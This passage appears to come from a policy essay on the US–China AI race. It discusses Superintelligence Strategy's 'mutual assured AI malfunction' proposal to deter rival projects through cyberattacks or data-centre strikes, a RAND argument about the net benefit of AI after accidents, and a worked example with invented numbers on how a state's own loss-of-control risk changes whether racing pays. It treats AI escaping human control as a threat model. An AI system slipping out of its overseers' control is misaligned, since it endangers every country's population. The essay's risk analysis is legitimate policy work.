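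### A rival's accident and the price of one's own

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives security agencies a reason to study loss of control without giving up their outward focus. If one state loses control of a very powerful AI, every other state is in danger. The paper lists loss of control as a national security problem alongside competition between states and terrorism. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, former chair of the NSCAI.

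Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would probably respond with sabotage. They proposed instead that states deter one another from reckless projects by preparing to disable them, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

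Rendall and colleagues are less confident about deterrence of this kind. They are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a determined project, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over research that looks harmless. They think a state would be more likely to take that risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

The argument that a rival's accident threatens everyone also applies to accidents at home. If American agencies should worry that a Chinese laboratory will lose control of a system, Chinese agencies should worry equally about laboratories in California, and so should Americans. An American agency that studied this danger only in China would miss the United States, whose companies build the most capable models.

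The July 2026 RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) makes an argument that also applies to ordinary AI. Jackson suggests judging competitors by their net benefit from AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Drawing on Perrow's work, Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" as companies and governments connect AI agents to systems that are already complex. Jackson cites a business survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

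The first country to build advanced AI would gain the benefits and suffer the accidents over many years. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that this country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $60 billion to failures, while a slower country gains $70 billion and loses $10 billion. The slower country nets $60 billion a year, $20 billion more than the first. Jackson concludes that a country that manages risk well could overtake one that built advanced AI earlier.

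Jackson relies on hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements, and nobody yet knows how much harm accidents will do. The argument also fails if the winner gains a decisive advantage at once, because the slower country would have no time to catch up. But Katzke and Futerman think a race is most dangerous under those conditions. Where AI's advantages build up gradually, Jackson's reasoning directly challenges Hegseth's strategy, because the Pentagon can't calculate AI's net benefit without counting its errors.

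### What an analysis misses when it omits the racer's own risk

This example uses invented numbers to show how the risks on both sides combine. Two countries are competing to build a very powerful AI, and one of them must decide whether to race or go slower. It scores winning with its AI under control as 1, and a loss of control by either country as 0. It scores its rival winning with AI under control as *b*, which is close to 0 if the country thinks that would be a catastrophe and close to 1 if it would hardly mind.

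| | Racing | Going slower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being first | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of losing control if first | 30% | 10% |
| Rival's chance of losing control if the rival is first | 30% | 30% |
| Score from its own controlled win | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Score from the rival's controlled win | 0.2 × 0.7 × *b* = 0.14*b* | 0.5 × 0.7 × *b* = 0.35*b* |
| Total | 0.56 + 0.14*b* | 0.45 + 0.35*b* |

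Racing has the higher total only if *b* is below about 0.52. A government that considers its rival's victory bad but tolerable, at 0.6, should go slower, while one that puts it at 0.1 should race, because racing then scores 0.574 and going slower 0.485. So focusing on rivals can be right even for a government that has estimated the risk from its own AI honestly.

But that answer holds only while racing carries less than a 41 percent chance of losing control, with *b* still at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged. At 41 percent the two choices are equal, and above that the country should go slower even though it dreads its rival's victory.

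An analyst who ignored the country's own risk, setting it to zero, would find neither threshold. Racing would score 0.8 + 0.14*b* and going slower would score 0.5 + 0.35*b*, so racing would score higher for every *b* from 0 to 1. The analyst would therefore recommend racing even to a government that didn't mind which country won.

The example also shows why talks with a rival could matter. If going slower persuaded the rival to be more careful too, and cut its risk from 30 to 10 percent, racing would be better only if *b* were below about 0.35. The example leaves out war, theft and partial failures, and a real government would not know any of these numbers precisely.

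Intelligence agencies can help estimate how fast a rival is moving and how careless it is. Estimates of the racer's own risk have to come from people who test its systems, and they may disagree as widely as the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey did about loss of control. If so, some would put the risk from racing well below 41 percent and others far above it. Better intelligence about China would not show which of them were right.
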